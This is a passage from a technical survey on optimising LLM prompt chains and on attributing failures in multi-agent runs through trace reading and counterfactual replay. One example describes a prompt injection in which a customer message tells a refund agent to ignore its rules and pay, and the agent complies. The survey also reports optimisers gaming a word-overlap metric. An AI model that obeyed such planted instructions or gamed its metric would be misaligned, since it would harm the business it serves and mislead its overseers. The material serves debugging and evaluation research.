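−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sup>+</sup>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sup>−</sup>)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>).

This quantity is small when the better output gets a much higher score than the worse one. The local score should rank outputs in the same order as the final scores they lead to. The scorer can learn from the refunds that follow that records should mention faults, so nobody has to write that rule.

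Optimas then picks a component at random and looks for a change that raises that component's local score. It runs the whole chain on a small validation set and keeps the change only if the final score rises too. After keeping a change, it collects new pairs and trains the scorers further. Otherwise the scorers would go out of date, because a new decision prompt can change which records are useful, and a new extraction prompt can produce records that the later scorers were not trained on.

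The researchers tested Optimas on five chains. The last column shows how often the local score preferred the output with the higher expected final score, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Chain | Test cases | Unoptimised | Best other optimiser | Optimas | Local score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 99 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 85% |
| Medical questions | 500 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 65% |
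| Biomedical search | 96 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 77% |
| HotPotQA | 100 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 72% |
| Writing code | 70 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 91% |

Optimas had the highest score on every chain, but some of the margins were tiny. In product recommendation, it got three more answers right out of 99 than the unoptimised chain. Besides adjusting prompts, Optimas trained models, chose between models or changed the number of retrieved passages, depending on the chain, so its gains can't all be attributed to prompts.

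The results also contain signs of noise. On the coding task, chains tuned by the other three optimisers tested all scored lower than the unoptimised chain. In a separate test on HotPotQA, Optimas considered 3, 5, 7 or 10 candidate prompts at a time, and the final scores were 28, 19, 30 and 24. Scores should not rise and fall like this as candidates are added unless chance strongly affects the optimiser's result.

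The local scores were right 78% of the time on average. An LLM judge, GPT-4o with 20 examples to learn from, was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. So when a judge gives an intermediate output a higher score, the final result may not be better. But the test was hard, since both outputs in a pair came from the same component on the same input. A judge may still catch gross errors, and newer models may do better.

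A component test can therefore be trained to predict the whole chain's result to a useful degree, but even the learned scores ranked more than a fifth of pairs wrongly. They also apply to only one chain and need retraining as it changes. The researchers found that more accurate local scores led to better final results within a single chain, but this pattern did not hold across chains. The local scores for the coding chain were right 91% of the time, yet its final score rose by only about 2 points, while HotPotQA gained 17 points with local scores that were right 72% of the time.

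Improving one component at a time can also miss better combinations, even when the local scores are accurate. *Optimas* proves that, under certain conditions, this method reaches a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. The refund chain with its two old prompts is already such a configuration, so the method would miss the better pair. MIPRO and ADOPT could find that pair because they try changes to both prompts together.

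### Can optimisation replace tracing?

A developer with a good optimiser may see no need to find out which prompt caused a failure, since the shop wants correct refunds. If a search over combinations finds the better pair of prompts, it has dealt with their interaction without anyone measuring it. It has also tested the new prompts on many cases, whereas a developer who traces one failure may spend a day on a fault that affects one customer. The refusal to refund the leaking kettle had several possible causes and repairs, and an optimiser can try combinations of repairs without settling on a cause. If the first result isn't good enough, the documentation for DSPy, the programming library that includes MIPRO, suggests running the optimiser again on the improved chain.

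*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), an audit of prompt optimisers, lends this view some support. Chen compared GEPA, which has a language model read run traces and rewrite the prompts in response, with a much simpler method that makes no diagnosis. The simpler method shows a language model a few random examples, asks it for new prompts, tests them, and keeps the best. On GPT-4.1 mini, both averaged 61.1% over six tasks, and the simpler method used 55% fewer runs.

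Although the two methods tied overall, their results differed by task. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotPotQA, and the simple method was still slightly behind after six times as many runs. On HoVer, which also requires several searches, the simple method scored 5 points higher. Chen points out that GEPA differs from the simple method in several ways, so its advantage on HotPotQA may not come from reading traces. In ADOPT's more specific ablation, removing the analysis that produces advice for each step lowered accuracy by 5 points on HotPotQA and 4 on HoVer. Some tracing therefore seems to help optimisers, even when the diagnosis is only a language model's opinion.

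Prompt optimisers also can't fix faults that lie outside the prompts. If the program never passes the customer's message to the decision step, rewording the decision prompt cannot recover a leak that the customer mentioned but the extraction step left out. The story chain's developer stopped "The End" from appearing more than once by moving it out of the prompts and into code. A developer has to know roughly where a fault lies to think of a repair like that.

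An optimiser also fits whatever the metric rewards. On HotPotQA, *Optimas* scored answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, with a penalty for extra words. The local scorer learned to give shorter outputs higher scores, and the optimised prompt limited output length. This raises the score whether or not the answers contain better information. If the refund shop scored only the amount paid, an optimiser could likewise choose prompts that reach the right amount for the wrong reason.

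Selecting the best of many candidates makes the winner look better than it is, because its score usually reflects luck as well as quality. In Chen's tests, a prompt for following precise instructions scored 96.7% on the examples used to select it and 51.5% on new ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a longer search raised the score on the selection examples and lowered it on new ones. A developer who reports the optimiser's own best score could therefore ship a chain that is no better than the old one.

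Automatic optimisation can also use a lot of tokens. ADOPT used 43 million tokens and about 11 hours to optimise the five prompts for HoVer, while MIPRO used 76 million tokens and GEPA 31 million. ADOPT needed under 6 million for the two prompts for HotPotQA. The bill can still be small on a cheap model, and GEPA cost Chen about $11 per task with GPT-4.1 mini. A larger model would cost more, and the developer may have to pay again whenever a new model or a redesigned step changes which prompts work best.

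Even a successful optimisation leaves the original failure unexplained. ADOPT's estimates of each step's contribution come closest to an explanation, but they are averages over many cases, and ADOPT uses them to decide where to generate more candidates. Without them, accuracy was 0.68 instead of 0.69 on HotPotQA and unchanged on HoVer, though the search on HoVer used 62 million tokens instead of 43 million. Such estimates could show that the extraction prompt matters more than the reply prompt on average, but not whether the extraction prompt or the sorting prompt cost the customer with the leaking kettle $40.

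## Finding the cause of a failure from the recorded run

If the shop refused to refund the leaking kettle, the trace of that run might show why, which averages over many cases can't do. Failure attribution means naming the step or agent responsible for a failed run. Usually a person or an LLM judge reads the trace and picks one step, without rerunning the system. The people who built chains in PromptChainer looked for faults in much the same way. A model can read a trace in seconds, so the main question is how often it picks the right step. That depends on what counts as the right step, which researchers disagree about.

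### The decisive error

Most researchers look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this formally. Let τ be a failed run, and let τ<sup>(*i*)</sup> be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step *i* and let the later steps continue from there. *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The decisive step is then

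*d* = min{*i* : *Z*(τ<sup>(*i*)</sup>) = 0}.

In the kettle run, the decision step applied the policy correctly to a record that omitted the leak, and the reply step only phrased the refusal. If the sorting step had chosen the label "faulty item", and that label had led the extraction step to record the leak, the remaining steps would have paid the refund. In that case, the decisive error is the sorting step's label, two steps before the refusal first appears.

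If the extraction step would have left out the leak regardless of the label, correcting only the label or only the record might not have saved the run. The run would then contain two mistakes but no decisive error. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule, based on each step's job. If a step is supposed to catch an earlier mistake and misses it, they blame that step, because the run was still recoverable until then. Suppose the shop added a prompt that compares each decision with the customer's message, and this prompt let the refusal through. Their rule would attribute the failure to the new prompt, while the formula would still attribute it to the sorting step.

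All these rules also treat the corrected run as if it had one fixed outcome. With sampling, the outcome can vary between runs, so a correction might raise the chance of a refund from 20% to 70%, and a single yes or no doesn't describe that effect.

### The first benchmark

Most attribution methods are tested on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The tasks required web searches and general reasoning. Of these runs, 126 came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically, and they average about 9 steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and average about 52 steps.

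Experts read each log and agreed, over several rounds, on which agent was responsible for the failure, which step was decisive, and why. Nobody reran the systems with that step corrected, so the labels are the experts' judgements about what a correction would have done.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of using an LLM judge. It could read the whole log at once, go through the log step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The headline result was that the best method named the right step only about 14% of the time. Liao and colleagues list these results for judges that did not know the right answer to the task:

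| Method | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Whole log at once | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Step by step | 34% | 7% | 28% | 18% |
| Halving | 36% | 7% | 30% | 17% |

Reading the whole log helped the judge find the right agent, but no method was much better than chance at finding the right step. Using a newer model made no difference by itself. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole log at once, it found the right step in 16% of the short runs and 3% of the long ones.

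MAST classifies failures in multi-agent systems. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organises 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. A team can use MAST to learn that its agents often stop without checking their answer, but it doesn't identify the step that ruined a particular run.

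TRAIL marks every error in a trace, whether or not it affected the outcome. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, count more than one error in 81% of TRAIL's 143 traces, and an average of about four per trace. Anyone looking for a single decisive error must therefore often choose among several real errors.

### Logs without inputs

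Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In the kettle run, such a log would show the label "Unwanted item" without the customer's message, so a reader could not tell that the label was wrong. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably identify the cause from these logs.

They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete traces. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. To measure how much the extra information helps, they hid parts of it from the same judge, which could search the trace and knew the right answer to the task:

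| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the steps | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

This is good evidence that missing inputs make the causes of failures harder to find, because the runs and labels stayed the same and only the visible information changed. Developers can record all of this information for their own chains. Even so, the judge identified the right step in only 30% of cases, and in 26% when it wasn't given the right answer to the task.

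Chen and colleagues also let the judge test its diagnoses by rerunning the system from a chosen step, and its step accuracy rose to 33%. The gain is about seven runs out of 220, so it could be due to chance.

### Better methods in late 2026

Recent methods reach much higher accuracy on Who&When by making the judge work out how information moved through the run. EMFA, from Liao and colleagues, traces back from the visible failure through the steps that supplied the information. In the kettle run, it would go from the reply back to the decision, the extracted facts and the label. A model then reads these steps in order and notes where an error enters, is carried forward or gets corrected. EMFA separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. EMFA produces at most four possible causes, and a model judges which one, if repaired, would have made the run succeed.

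With GPT-4o and no access to the right answer, EMFA identified the right step in 50% of the short runs and 33% of the long ones, or about 82 of the 184 failures (45%). Removing the search for loops lowered accuracy on the short runs to 33%. Removing the search for spreading errors lowered it to 13% on the short runs and 2% on the long ones.

DCFA also builds a graph of how the steps depend on each other, but it is given the right answer to the task. At best, it found 53% of the decisive steps in the short runs, with the open model DeepSeek-R1, and 24% in the long runs, with GPT-5. When DeepSeek-R1 was given the whole log at once, it found only 17% in the short runs, so most of the gain came from the method.

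To compare suspects, DCFA has a model write a corrected version of every step. It then joins the corrected steps up to step *i* to the original steps after it, and a model predicts the final answer. If *S<sub>i</sub>* is the similarity between the predicted answer and the right one, the credit for correcting step *i* is

Δ*S<sub>i</sub>* = *S<sub>i</sub>* − *S*<sub>*i*−1</sub>.

This credit can differ from the effect of an actual correction. In the kettle run, the corrected label would be followed by the original record, which doesn't mention the leak. The predicted answer might still be a refusal, so the sorting step would get no credit, even if a correct label would have led the extraction step to record the leak. The score also measures what each correction adds after all the earlier ones, while a Shapley value averages over every order. These comparisons raised average accuracy from 30.1%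 to 32.7% and increased the time per run from about 32 seconds to 300.

Other researchers train models specifically for attribution, which requires many labelled failures. *AgenTracer* describes how to create these automatically, by rerunning failed runs with changes and by inserting errors. On the resulting dataset, *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 63% step accuracy for its trained model, compared with 33% for the general model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures can't be compared directly with those for Who&When, because the runs and the labelling methods are different.

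### When experts choose different steps

One of DCFA's examples shows how a failure can have several plausible causes. A team of agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, the web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions, and at step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on unchecked. At step 12, another agent made up a solution, and the team gave the wrong answer. DCFA identified step 12 as the cause, which matches the label. But someone who thinks the search agent should have found the complete definitions could reasonably blame step 8.

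*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure, and that benchmarks with a single right answer therefore underrate LLM judges. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, the team hired three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, to read the same 289 failed runs. The experts worked separately and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. The disagreement rate between some pairs of experts reached about 60%.

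This is strong evidence that a step marked by one expert can't be treated as the only right answer. It is weaker evidence of how often experts would disagree on the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, because In and colleagues asked for every contributing step. A strict expert may mark more steps than a lenient one. In and colleagues also deliberately gave the experts no guidance about what a good run should look like.

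Labellers agree more when the question is narrower. TraceElephant's labellers, who had to choose one step under a written rule, had an agreement score of 0.64 before they discussed their choices, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people who sorted software failures into broad categories reached 0.93 on a similar scale.

In and colleagues then scored LLM judges by how well they ranked the steps. A step ranks higher when more experts mark it, and each model read every run three times to produce its own ranking. A score of 1 means that the model's ranking matches the experts', with the most weight on the top steps:

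| Ranking | Long runs | Short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

In and colleagues conclude that the low scores on Who&When came from the benchmark's design and not from the models' lack of ability. A comparison with Wang and colleagues' test of GPT-5 gives this some support, since GPT-5 did no better than chance on Who&When, while GPT-5.1 scored well above chance on MP-Bench. Both groups gave the judge the whole log at once, and both benchmarks use CaptainAgent and Magentic-One on the same kinds of task.

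But the two tests differ in more than format. MP-Bench has new runs and labels, and it combines three readings by the judge. A ranking can also earn partial credit where a single choice would earn none. To isolate the effect of the format, In and colleagues would have to score the same readings of the same runs both ways.

### Right without reading

Naagarajan and Streif raise the opposite concern, that a method may score well without reading the run. They collected failures from τ-bench, a test environment where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. On three of their sets, a rule that always picked the last step as the cause was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o, reading the runs as a judge, did worse than this rule on all three.

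The last-step rule works because of how the labels were made. For each failure, a program looked for the earliest change to the database after which the right actions could no longer achieve the customer's goal. It found one in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal could still be achieved. For these, Naagarajan and Streif by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Among only the failures with a confirmed step, the rule did little better than chance.

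The kettle refusal would be one of the failures without a confirmed step, because the shop can still pay the $40 and so no step in the run made the refund impossible. Their convention would assign the failure to the step where the chain gave up, even if an early label caused the refusal.

The shortcut doesn't work everywhere. Even in their own data, always naming the last step was right only 15% of the time for one agent that made harmful changes more often. On Who&When, the best fixed rule was to name the last step for long runs (right 12% of the time) and the first step for short runs (16%). A judge could therefore score about the same as the 2025 headline figure of 14% without reading anything. EMFA's results are about 21 and 34 points above these rules, so the recent progress is real, at least in matching the experts' labels.

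Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting a method's gain over the best fixed rule instead of its raw accuracy. None of the methods they ran themselves on agent traces clearly beat that rule after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Several published systems did, with up to 3.2 times its accuracy.

Deliberately inserting errors avoids disputes about labels but can create other shortcuts. *Who&When Pro* is a benchmark of 12,326 failures made by replaying a successful run up to a chosen step and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes a run only if the error turned success into failure. The label therefore identifies a mistake that changed the outcome.

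Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that injecting errors left marks in the traces. In 310 of 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, the recorded reasoning stopped at the injected error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning as the error was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 found 59% of the errors by reading the traces. Small models trained on labels from these runs scored almost 100%, but they lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.

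AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected errors with mistakes that agents made on their own, has a similar problem. A simple classifier that saw only the words of one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50% overall. The classifier scored higher on the injected errors, 66% to 48%, but GPT-4.1 scored higher on the natural failures, 55% to 20%. A developer choosing a judge for real failures should therefore look at its results on natural ones.

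### Can both criticisms be right?

Scores on Who&When are too low in the view of In and colleagues, while Naagarajan and Streif show that scores on some other sets can be high without any skill. These findings are compatible because they concern different sets of runs, and they have the same cause. When a run has no unique decisive error, a benchmark that requires one has to label a step anyway. If experts pick one of several plausible steps, the benchmark marks other reasonable answers as wrong. Where a convention puts the label at the end, a rule can find it by always choosing the end, without reading the run.

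A further test by Naagarajan and Streif shows how much the definition matters. They told an open model, Mistral-Small-24B, that when an agent gives up, the label marks the point where it does so. The model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. The runs were the same, so much of its earlier error came from using a different definition of "decisive". This supports the view of In and colleagues that low scores can reflect a disagreement over definitions. But even with the added instruction, the model did worse than the rule of always naming the last step, so its higher accuracy is not evidence of skill either.

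The more optimistic claim by In and colleagues, that models can attribute failures effectively, needs a similar check. They compared the models with random rankings but not with a fixed ranking by position, such as one that always puts the earliest steps first. The models agreed with experts more than chance would predict, but some of that agreement could come from where the experts' marks tend to fall.

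### What a trace can establish

A decisive error is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but a trace records only the run that took place. The labels in Who&When are therefore experts' opinions about the effect of a correction, and a judge that matched every label would only have matched those opinions.

Two versions of the extraction prompt could both leave out the leak when the label is "unwanted item" but differ when it is "faulty item", with one recording the leak and the other still leaving it out. Correcting the label on the kettle message would have led to a refund with the first version, but might not have with the second. Both versions produce the same intermediate outputs on that message, so a reader cannot tell from the outputs which case applies.

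A full trace also contains the prompts, so a reader can try to predict what each step would have done with a different input. For ordinary code, the prediction can often be exact. The decision step is nearly as predictable, because the refund policy almost fully determines its answer. For the extraction step, any prediction is a guess about how a model would respond to one changed word. EMFA and DCFA also rely on such guesses when they judge or simulate a correction.

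A trace is better for narrowing a failure to a few likely causes. In the kettle run, the main ones were the sorting and extraction steps. In a run of 50 steps, narrowing the search like this would save a developer much more time. EMFA identified the right agent in 67% of the short runs and 74% of the long ones, so it often finds the right part of a system even when it picks the wrong step.

In and colleagues found that combining one reading from each of three models produced better-ranked shortlists than three readings by the best single model. The best combinations scored 0.50 on the long runs and 0.82 on the short ones, compared with 0.44 and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone.

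The best repair may still be at a step that isn't on the list. An effective fix can be at the earliest cause of a failure, but it doesn't have to be (*ReplayRCA*, 2026). For example, the shop could give the decision step the customer's original message, even though that step made no mistake. The shop would have to rerun the chain to find out whether the customer then gets the $40.

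## Rerunning a failure with one step changed

The trace of the kettle run doesn't show whether the chain would have paid the $40 if the label had been correct or the record had mentioned the leak. A developer can test this with counterfactual replay, which means restoring the failed run to the point just before a chosen step, changing what that step did, and running the rest of the chain again. If refunds are then much more common than in reruns without the change, the change caused the increase.

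### Replaying the refused refund

To test the sorting step's label, the shop would:

1. Restore the customer's message, the order record and the date of 13 April, exactly as the chain had them.
2. Replace the label "unwanted item" with "faulty item".
3. Run the extraction, decision and reply prompts from there, with their wording unchanged.
4. Repeat this 20 times, because sampling can make each rerun end differently, and count the refunds.
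5. Do another 20 reruns from the same point with the original label left in place.

The reruns with the original label are the control. They restart the chain in the same way but don't correct the label, so they show how often the chain recovers by chance. The developer can also redraw the label instead of replacing it, by running the sorting prompt again on the same message and keeping whatever it returns.

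With invented results, the experiment might look like this:

| Label | Recorded facts | Refunds in 20 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn | Rerun | 5 |
| Original | Rerun | 1 |
| Corrected | Rerun | 13 |
| Original | Original | 0 |
| Original | Corrected | 8 |

Correcting the label raises the refund rate from 5% to 65%. Correcting the facts while leaving the label wrong raises it from 0% to 40%. The new traces would also show how often the extraction prompt records the leak when the label is right.

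The number of reruns matters because a few reruns can show a difference by chance. A result of thirteen refunds against one is very unlikely to be chance, but three against none could be if there were only five reruns of each kind.

### Restoring the run

Replay requires a more complete record than most logs contain. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a tool that makes such records for multi-agent systems. It stores every call to a model or tool, with the full request, the settings, the result and the call's place in the order of events. For a replay, SymTrace restarts the program and returns the stored result for each call until the chosen step, where it switches to live calls. If a request before that step differs from the stored one, the replay stops.

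For the refund chain, the record would have to include the exact prompts, the model version, the date and the order data. Suppose the customer complained and the shop paid the $40 by hand. A replay that looked up order 5521 in the live database would find a refund already on it, and the decision step might refuse for a new reason.

Tools that change something outside the program are harder to replay. If the chain paid refunds itself, 13 successful reruns would pay the customer $520. Supplying a stored "payment succeeded" message avoids this, but it doesn't create a payment, so a later step that looks for one in the live system won't find it. Luan and colleagues therefore require that later steps don't depend on such a change, or that the developer can reset or restore the outside system. Even reading from a live service can fail during a replay. In one of their cases, Wikipedia answered the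 original run but rejected the replay's request with a "too many requests" error.

A copy of the program's data can also omit something that affects the rerun. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored them and compared the results with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

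The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Saving that position removed every divergence. Five copies of the same state had agreed with each other in all 24 cases, so a tester who compared only copies would have missed the problem. But the final score never changed in these tests, so the effect on conclusions about real agents is unknown.

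Whether a replay counts as faithful also depends on what the tester compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the original runs on printed outputs, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference came from printed expiry times for login tokens. When they compared only the database changes and test results, 66 replays matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets.

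Ignoring the printed text isn't always safe, because a live agent would read it. Matching on everything isn't always enough either. One run passed all the checks under both settings, but the two reconstructions still behaved differently. The same short program added a playlist after one and lacked permission to do so after the other, because the login tokens differed.

### Reruns that succeed with nothing changed

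Restoring the early part of a run exactly doesn't guarantee that the rest will repeat. In tests on 536 failures, Luan and colleagues found that replays up to the faulty step reproduced the same failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for complete reruns. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 39 of them failed at least once.

A developer therefore has to compare the recovery rate after a repair with the rate when nothing is repaired, which was nearly half for one set of failed orders in *Worse Together*. In tests by Luan and colleagues on harder web tasks, rerunning the whole task without guidance repaired only 6.9% of failures, even with three attempts. *DoVer* (2025) reports recovering 18–28% of failed runs on two sets of tasks by editing messages and resuming from a checkpoint. That would be a large effect if about 7% of failed runs recovered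 without a repair, but no effect if nearly half did.

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) measured both rates in seven combinations of system and task, with 50 failed runs in each. An LLM judge labeled some errors as not decisive on their own. The researchers then restarted the run at each of these errors, once with the original step and once with a corrected one.

| System and task | Success with original step | Success with corrected step | Gain in points |
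|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | 46.2 |
| MathChat, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | 41.0 |
| ChatDev, multiple-choice questions | 8.0% | 35.8% | 27.8 |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | 23.0 |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% | 7.3 |
| Magentic-One, general assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | 4.9 |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 |

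The corrections for school mathematics added little, but without the placebo for comparison, they would look better than those for multiple-choice questions. The last three gains could all be due to chance.

The first four are real effects of the corrections, but they may not come from removing the marked errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced many of the runs. On a multiple-choice question, a single step written by a stronger model can bring the run closer to the correct answer. To check this, the researchers would also have needed to have Gemini rewrite steps that contained no error.

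### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example in which the most obvious step to blame is the wrong one. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the payment tool and writes a polite confirmation. The payment call issued the refund, but it only carried out the decision made in the step before.

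Shah's software can change a recorded run in five ways:

- redraw a step from the same model and the same input;
- replace the step's action with a chosen one;
- replace the result that a tool returned;
- edit the history that the model sees at that step;
- use a different model from that step on.

It then runs the remaining steps several times and reports how much the share of bad outcomes changed, with a confidence interval. Attribution relies mainly on redrawing because nobody has to write a correction. For each step, the developer can estimate how often the run would have ended well if that step had gone differently by chance.

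Redrawing a step also reruns every step after it, so a step that had nothing to do with a failure can seem to matter. Suppose the chain in the invented refund example began with a step that identifies the message's language and always returns "English". Redrawing that step would still lead to a refund in 25% of reruns, because the sorting step would run again and sometimes choose the right label. The language step would seem to matter as much as the sorting step.

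Shah blames the latest step for which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome. Redrawing the sorting step saves the run, by leading to a refund, in 5 of 20 reruns. Redrawing the extraction step with the label held fixed leads to only one refund, too few to rule out that it has no effect. Under Shah's rule, the sorting step is therefore to blame.

However, the answer can change with the number of reruns. If the true refund rate after redrawing the extraction step is 5%, then 1,000 reruns would show that it is above zero, and the rule would pick the extraction step instead. A developer can avoid this by comparing how much the refund rate drops from each step to the next, since the size of the true drop doesn't depend on the number of reruns. The rate stays at 25% between the language step and the sorting step, falls by 20 points once the label is fixed, and by another 5 once the facts are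 fixed too.

Redrawing also can't find a prompt that makes the same mistake every time, so it is best for finding where a run was unlucky. If the sorting prompt labels every message containing "send back" as an unwanted item, a redraw returns the same label and the refund rate doesn't change. Replacing the label by hand would reveal the problem, because replacement shows where a different output would have helped.

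### When a failure needs two mistakes

When a failure requires two steps to both go wrong, testing steps one at a time gives misleading totals. Shah built an artificial three-step example in which the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The third step has no effect. Let *q* be the probability that a redrawn step goes wrong. The run is certain to fail if both steps stay as they were in the failed run, and it fails with probability *q*<sup>2</sup> if both are redrawn. The two steps' choices therefore account for 1 − *q*<sup>2</sup> of the failure probability. In Shah's example this is 0.91, so *q* is 0.3.

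Redrawing the first of the two steps also redraws the second, which lowers the failure probability from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3. These reductions, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, but the total reduction to explain is only 0.91.

The Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over all orders, avoids the double counting. Here a step contributes when it keeps its original mistake instead of being redrawn. If it is the first to be fixed in this way, the failure probability rises from 0.09 to 0.3. If it is the second, the probability rises from 0.3 to 1. Its value is

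½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

Shah's software used repeated simulated runs to estimate 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and nearly zero for the third. The three estimates summed to 0.909, compared with a true total of 0.91.

The software therefore gives the right answer where the answer is known. Shah validated it only on synthetic cases like this one, and used mock tools instead of real ones with side effects. Real chains add a problem because their steps aren't independent. To estimate the sorting step's share, the software would sometimes keep the original facts while redrawing the label. This can pair a "faulty item" label with a record that mentions no fault, a combination the chain might almost never produce, and the refund decision for that input would affect the shares.

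### Searching for a correction

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest correction that turns a failure into a success. For each step of a failed run, a model proposes three small corrections. If any of them leads to success, CausalFlow counts the step as responsible and keeps the successful correction that changes the least text. In the kettle example, that correction might change "unwanted" to "faulty" or add "leaks" to the facts.

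CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in arithmetic, programming, difficult web questions and medical browsing. For the web and medical questions, it used a model to predict whether the edited run would succeed instead of running the remaining steps. The researchers checked samples of these predicted repairs by hand and confirmed 91% of the sampled web repairs and 86% of the medical ones.

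The model that proposed corrections could also see the right answer, but was told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered performance by 21 points on the web questions, where the full method had repaired only 22% of failures, so most of those repairs probably depended on it. On programming tasks, withholding the answer did no harm, because running the code provided a separate check.

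Blaming a step because one of three reruns succeeds after it is changed is risky in a chain that samples its later steps. If reruns succeed 20% of the time with nothing corrected, at least one of three will succeed 49% of the time, so a step that didn't cause the failure will often look responsible. *VERSE* (2026), which repairs failed runs of coding agents, counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. In this example, that would reduce the chance of a false repair from 20% with a single replay to 4%.

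On the programming tasks, having the model revise its whole answer repaired 80% of failures, about twice the 41% that CausalFlow repaired with small corrections. Small corrections are more useful for showing a developer where a change would be enough to fix the failure.

*AgenTracer* uses replay to make training data. For each failed run, a model that knows the right answer corrects the first step, and the system runs the rest. If the run still fails, the model corrects the second step instead, and so on. The first step whose correction makes the run succeed is labelled decisive. This method, together with inserting errors into successful runs, produced more than 2,000 labelled failures. A small model trained on them, working without the right answer, found 37% of the decisive steps in Who&When's short runs and 21% in the long ones.

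The procedure tries each correction once and has no control rerun without a correction. If a rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, 41% of runs will have succeeded by luck by the fifth step. The labels will therefore tend to mark too early a step in long runs, and a model trained on them may learn to do the same. AgenTracer's labels still have an advantage over experts' labels, because each is backed by a run that succeeded after the correction.

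### One correction each from thirteen models

The benchmark *ReplayRCA* scores diagnoses by replay and includes the placebo that these methods lack. Its failures come from a simulated shop's back office, where agents refund late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final state, including refund amounts to the cent. The simulation itself is deterministic, so the software can restore any point in a run by repeating the recorded actions, and it confirms that every tool result matches the original.

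The researchers kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three new attempts and rarely corrected on its own after a restart. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. Thirteen models each read every failed run and chose one step to change and a replacement action, but they couldn't send the agent any advice. The original agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from its own original action.

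If *Y* is 1 for a successful continuation and 0 for a failed one, the score for replacing action *a<sub>t</sub>* at step *t* with *a*′ is

⅕ Σ<sub>j</sub> *Y<sub>j</sub>*(*t*, *a*′) − ⅕ Σ<sub>j</sub> *Y<sub>j</sub>*(*t*, *a<sub>t</sub>*).

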